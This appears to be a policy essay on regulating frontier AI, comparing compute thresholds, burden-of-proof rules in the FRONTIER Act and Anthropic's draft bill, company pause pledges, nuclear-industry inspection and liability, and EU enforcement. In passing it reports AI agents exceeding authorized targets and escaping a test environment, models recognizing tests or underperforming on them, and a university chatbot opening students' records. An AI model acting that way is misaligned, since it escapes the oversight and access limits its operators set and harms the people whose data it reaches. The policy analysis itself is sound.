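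Their deeper objection is that capability is a poor guide to harm. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and adopting those products. Most effects on society come with adoption, which they expect to take decades, so regulators would have time to control uses instead of models. They also consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. In OpenAI's tests, a newer and more capable model went beyond its authorized target far less often than an older one, which gives some support to their claim that capability is a poor guide to harm.

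This argument is strong on how often accidents happen but weaker on how bad the worst one could be, because a system cannot cause harm beyond its abilities, and a more capable system has more ways to cause harm. For example, a more contagious strain of a virus does not make a technician more likely to prick a finger, but it can turn that accident from a single illness into a pandemic. A virus can spread without anyone choosing to adopt it, whereas an AI agent needs computers, accounts and permissions, so restricting its access can limit the harm as long as the agent cannot get around the restrictions.

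The two sides could test part of their disagreement by measuring how often more capable agents get past limits on their access in realistic tests that the agents do not recognize as tests. If the agents rarely did, controlling use would look sufficient for longer. If they did so more often, or if testers could no longer tell whether they had, the case for limiting capability would be stronger.

### Matching the limit to the missing evidence

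A regulator does not have to settle every part of this debate before acting, because different gaps in the evidence call for different limits.

| What the evidence cannot show | Limit that fits | Example | When to relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often modest accidents happen | Small deployment that grows with the record | Robotaxis in a few cities | When the record supports the planned exposure |
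| How the system behaves outside the conditions of its record | Use only in those conditions | Robotaxis on mapped streets without snow | When there is evidence from the new conditions |
| Whether all copies could fail together | A cap on what all copies can reach or spend in total, and a slow release of each new version | AI agents that share one model | When the company has counted joint failures under stress |
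| How often a catastrophe would happen, when a less dangerous version would do the job | A capability limit that names the dangerous property | Flu viruses altered to spread through the air | When the benefits are large and no safer method can provide them |
| Whether a system that recognizes tests would cause a catastrophe | A capability limit on new systems, and strict limits on access for existing ones | Long-term planning agents | When other evidence, such as reliable inspection of goals, can replace the tests |
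| Whether something is safe, when making it could itself cause an irreversible catastrophe | Do not build it | Mirror bacteria | When evidence that does not require making it rules out the danger |
| Whether a technology in wide use is safer than its replacement | Keep it, improve it, and close it only as something safer becomes available | German reactors and coal | When the replacement causes less harm |

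More than one row can apply to the same technology. An AI agent may be safe enough to book appointments, too poorly understood to manage a power grid, and built on a model whose successor nobody should train yet. The regulator can set a separate limit for each case, and should write down what evidence would change each limit. Otherwise, a temporary limit can outlast the danger, as the suspension of the tuberculosis projects may have done, or end because a company or government loses patience.

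## Making limits on use and capability hold

Even a well-chosen limit can fail if lawmakers act too late, tie it to a measurement that companies outgrow, or require a regulator to prove something nobody can prove. Recent AI laws and bills have most of these problems, and the nuclear industry has tried some of the remedies.

### Acting before the effects are known

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in gasoline, which refineries and car engines already depended on when governments acted against it.

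In about three years, AI has moved from the side of Collingridge's dilemma where risks are hard to study toward the side where slowing down is expensive. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers that letter premature, according to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). He argues that the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents, and that studying their risks was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about the pace, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. By then, slowing down had become far more expensive. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and on course for $50 billion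 by the end of June 2026, according to *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* (龙玥).

Amodei may be right that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about today's agents. But Collingridge thought governments could do more than act blindly or wait. He advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, look for mistakes early and keep alternatives available. For AI, that favors adopting measures early if they impose little burden and keep later choices open, such as a register of powerful models, a duty to report incidents and a legal power to suspend a model.

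Waiting to regulate does more harm when a technology spreads quickly. If use doubles every six months and a law takes two years to pass, 16 times as many people will depend on the technology by the time it passes. Companies then need time to comply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill before Congress, would give large developers a year after it became law to publish their safety frameworks. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release nearly five new models in that year.

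### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

A limit on capability needs something an inspector can measure, preferably before the model exists. Most laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 chips perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, and 10,000 chips perform 10²⁵ in the same time. The developer knows the figure roughly before training starts, and a model can't lower it by deliberately doing badly, as it might on a test.

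The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Like the Seveso thresholds for chemicals, both trigger duties without forbidding anything.

Training compute has proved a weak measure for deciding which models to regulate. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that a rule based on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had missed the Hugging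 Face incident. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. If the yearly gain were sixfold, a tenfold cut in the threshold would last about 15 months.

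Compute thresholds still have some use after the announcement, which covered "most" of the year's models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10²⁶. A threshold set there may therefore cover the most capable model but miss slightly less capable ones. backslashN argued that this is bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large data centers, because dangerous models may soon need only small data centers.

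The FRONTIER Act would make this problem harder to fix. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and lets officials raise that number but not lower it. Yet it also requires them to choose a level that covers every model posing a catastrophic risk, taking into account gains in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold. The bill's emergency powers also apply only to frontier models, so a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would generally not be covered. The European law handles this better, since the Commission can change the threshold and designate individual models below it.

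OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer.

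A regulator can reduce these problems by using each measure for a different purpose. A low compute threshold can decide which developers must register and open their models to testing, because compute is easy to check and hard to fake. The limit itself can then depend on what testers find, though those findings should be treated with caution because models may recognize tests. Spending is a useful backup measure, because a developer that finds a more efficient algorithm may keep its budget the same. The FRONTIER Act uses spending to decide which developers have extra duties, but only among those that have already crossed 10²⁶.

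### Who has to prove what

A new airliner cannot enter service until its manufacturer has convinced a regulator that it is safe. Under a law that puts the burden of proof on the government, a company can sell its product until the regulator shows that it is dangerous. The difference matters most when neither side has good evidence. If nobody can say whether a model would cause a catastrophe once in 100 years or once in 10,000, the first rule keeps it off the market and the second allows it to be sold.

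Neither of the two best-known American proposals requires approval before release. One is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The other, the FRONTIER Act, uses similar thresholds and also requires an imminent risk, but it treats the government's evidence very differently.

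| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to block a model | A federal court, at the request of the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce |
| When the developer can challenge the evidence | Before the block | Usually after it, if the danger is too urgent for notice |
| How a court treats the department's judgment | Without deference | It can overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary or unlawful |
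| Who may evaluate models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Evaluators with a government license |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. An earlier version seems to have been closer to Anthropic's approach. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a bill under which a state or federal attorney general would ask a court to block a model.

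Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft would have the court consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim cites the campaigner Nathan Calvin, who says the draft omits the harm of leaving the model alone. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that a member of Congress has also been trying to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act.

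*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft. Cimino said that the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody could use the power. He compared the procedure to existing emergency rules on workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that those rules deal with ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent, so the government should block first and argue afterward. He added that under the workplace rules a judge can halt a dangerous activity without first notifying the company.

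Officials could abuse the power to restrict models, particularly if they can threaten a company informally. Mowshowitz says the government has in effect already acted first and argued later in the case of Anthropic's Fable 5, and that its improvised approach damaged relations with allies. The FRONTIER Act would instead require written reasons, expiry dates and reports to Congress. It would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies better than a weak law that left officials looking for other ways to stop them.

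Neither bill does much about a danger that is serious but unlikely. Suppose a 45-day suspension costs $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The suspension is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 500, but few courts or officials would call a 1-in-500 chance imminent. The FRONTIER Act's regular evaluations are meant to deal with such risks. The evaluator weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, accounting for the probability of each. But tests, risk models and experience have so far failed to supply the probability of a catastrophe. If the evaluator can't estimate it, the model stays in use unless the law says otherwise.

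The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could then revise it to let officials lower the compute threshold.

### A promise that binds one company

A company can limit itself without a law. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace of development.

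That argument has some force, but rivals were already competing hard when Anthropic made the promise, and a commitment to pause matters only when a company has something to lose by pausing. Barkett and colleagues' test for drift, which compares each policy change with what prompted it, also counts against Anthropic, because the company gave its competitors' behavior as the reason, not a discovery that its models were safer. In November, the organizers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the change. They also objected that the company was racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about.

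Anthropic has since made smaller promises. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes it might, the waits would add up to 12 weeks under Anthropic's promise and 12 to 18 months under the law Amodei wants.

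Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot check that promise, because he does not say what evidence would convince the company. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

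A company could instead promise to stop when named rivals do, which would not slow it down until they agreed. Every party would then need a way to catch cheating. In a paper from June 2026, which 龙玥 quotes, Anthropic warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever kept going during a pause might take the lead. The company has since begun to publish some of the figures that an agreement would need. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and verify such figures.

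### Mutual inspection in the nuclear industry

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to put pressure on one another. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn one another's at an annual meeting, and good grades can lower a plant's insurance costs. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains that rivals accepted this because another meltdown anywhere could have ended public support for all of them.

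American reactors improved, from producing less than 60 percent of their possible output around 1980 to about 90 percent two decades later. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules, and owners had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running.

INPO's limits were clearest at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which its inspectors criticized for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for change, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure worked much better once a regulator had closed the plant. Inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the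 NRC had caught in time.

Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are in a similar position, because one reckless company puts pressure on the rest and an accident would discredit them all. That is a good reason to try mutual inspection, but AI companies have more reason to resist it than the utilities did. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so they could show a visitor how a plant worked without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer could learn a trade secret worth billions.

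Independent auditors could avoid some of that problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors secure access to confidential information, including how companies use models internally. They also want a body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, so that companies can't choose the most lenient auditor. The paper's two highest levels of assurance, which include ruling out significant deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

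### Who pays for a catastrophe

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to limit itself. Insurers also assess the risk, and they lose money if they underestimate it. But liability and insurance both work poorly for catastrophes. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it, so even a perfectly enforced law would leave the public with most of the loss.

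The nuclear industry faced this problem before it had built many reactors. In 1957 a government study estimated that the worst reactor accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers offered about $60 million of liability cover per plant, less than 1 percent of that, and manufacturers were unwilling to go ahead without more protection. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to pay up to $500 million more and limited total liability to $560 million, or 8 percent of the estimated damage.

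The insurers' refusal shows that people with money at stake did not think anyone had established a reliable upper limit on the loss. It does not prove that nuclear power was too dangerous to insure, though people sometimes cite the Act as proof of this. The insurers had almost no accident record from which to set a price, and a single claim could have bankrupted them even if the chance of it was tiny. A regulator can likewise test a company's claim that its product is safe by asking how much cover an insurer will sell, at what price and with which exclusions.

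The Act now requires every American reactor owner to contribute to a common fund after a serious accident if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. Each owner therefore pays for the others' mistakes, which gives INPO's members a financial reason to inspect one another. An AI law could copy this arrangement for the largest developers, though $16 billion would cover only a small part of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

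Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make a licensed evaluator that approved a model immune from lawsuits over a resulting catastrophe, unless a victim could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The evaluator could still lose its license. Full liability might drive evaluators out of business, but some liability would give them a reason to be careful.

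### Enforcement in Europe

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

Those powers may not cover testing before release, where the July 2026 incident began. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after such incidents at both companies. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release covers this work. The counterargument is that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce risks from development as well as from sale and use. The exemption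 also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI meant its agents to stay in an isolated environment. A court would have to decide whether an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one.

The FRONTIER Act would avoid this dispute by listing development and internal use among the activities the government can suspend. A European amendment could do the same. Without one, a developer might face stricter rules for selling a tested model than for running an untested one on its own computers.

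International commitments are much weaker. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could help, since a flaw in one company's model may exist in another's. But the signers set no deadline and no common limit on risk, so one of them could release a dangerous model without clearly breaking the agreement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

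### Signs that a limit has stopped working

A limit can stay in force long after it has stopped restricting anything. A regulator can check a compute threshold by listing the ten most capable models each year and counting how many exceed it. If the number drops while abilities rise, better algorithms have made it possible to build highly capable models with less compute than the threshold. The regulator can check a limit on sales by comparing how much a company uses its models internally with how much its customers use them. A sharp rise in internal use may mean that the riskiest work has moved inside the company, where the limit does not apply.

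An absence of reported trouble can also be a bad sign. Suppose a company reports no near misses in three months, while similar companies record about three a month. If it had near misses at the same rate and recorded them all, the chance of it reporting none would be about 1 in 8,000. The company may be much safer than the others, or it may not be recording its near misses.

The second explanation is common in the experience of the AI auditor Anna August. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but had begun to open students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault when they learned of it, but nobody officially recorded it because no rule required them to. The European duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems does not begin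 until December 2027, and it would not cover this chatbot or a near miss that harmed nobody. August wants fixed legal deadlines for reporting, and audits that cover test environments as well as released products.

An inspector should also check who chose the evidence and how old it is. Amodei, whom Ball quotes, concedes that at Anthropic "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" from its safety reports. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software, and they want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Between audits, a regulator can test the limit directly by having an agent attempt a harmless action that the rules forbid, without warning the staff on duty. The regulator can then record whether anything stops the attempt and how long the company takes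 to report it.
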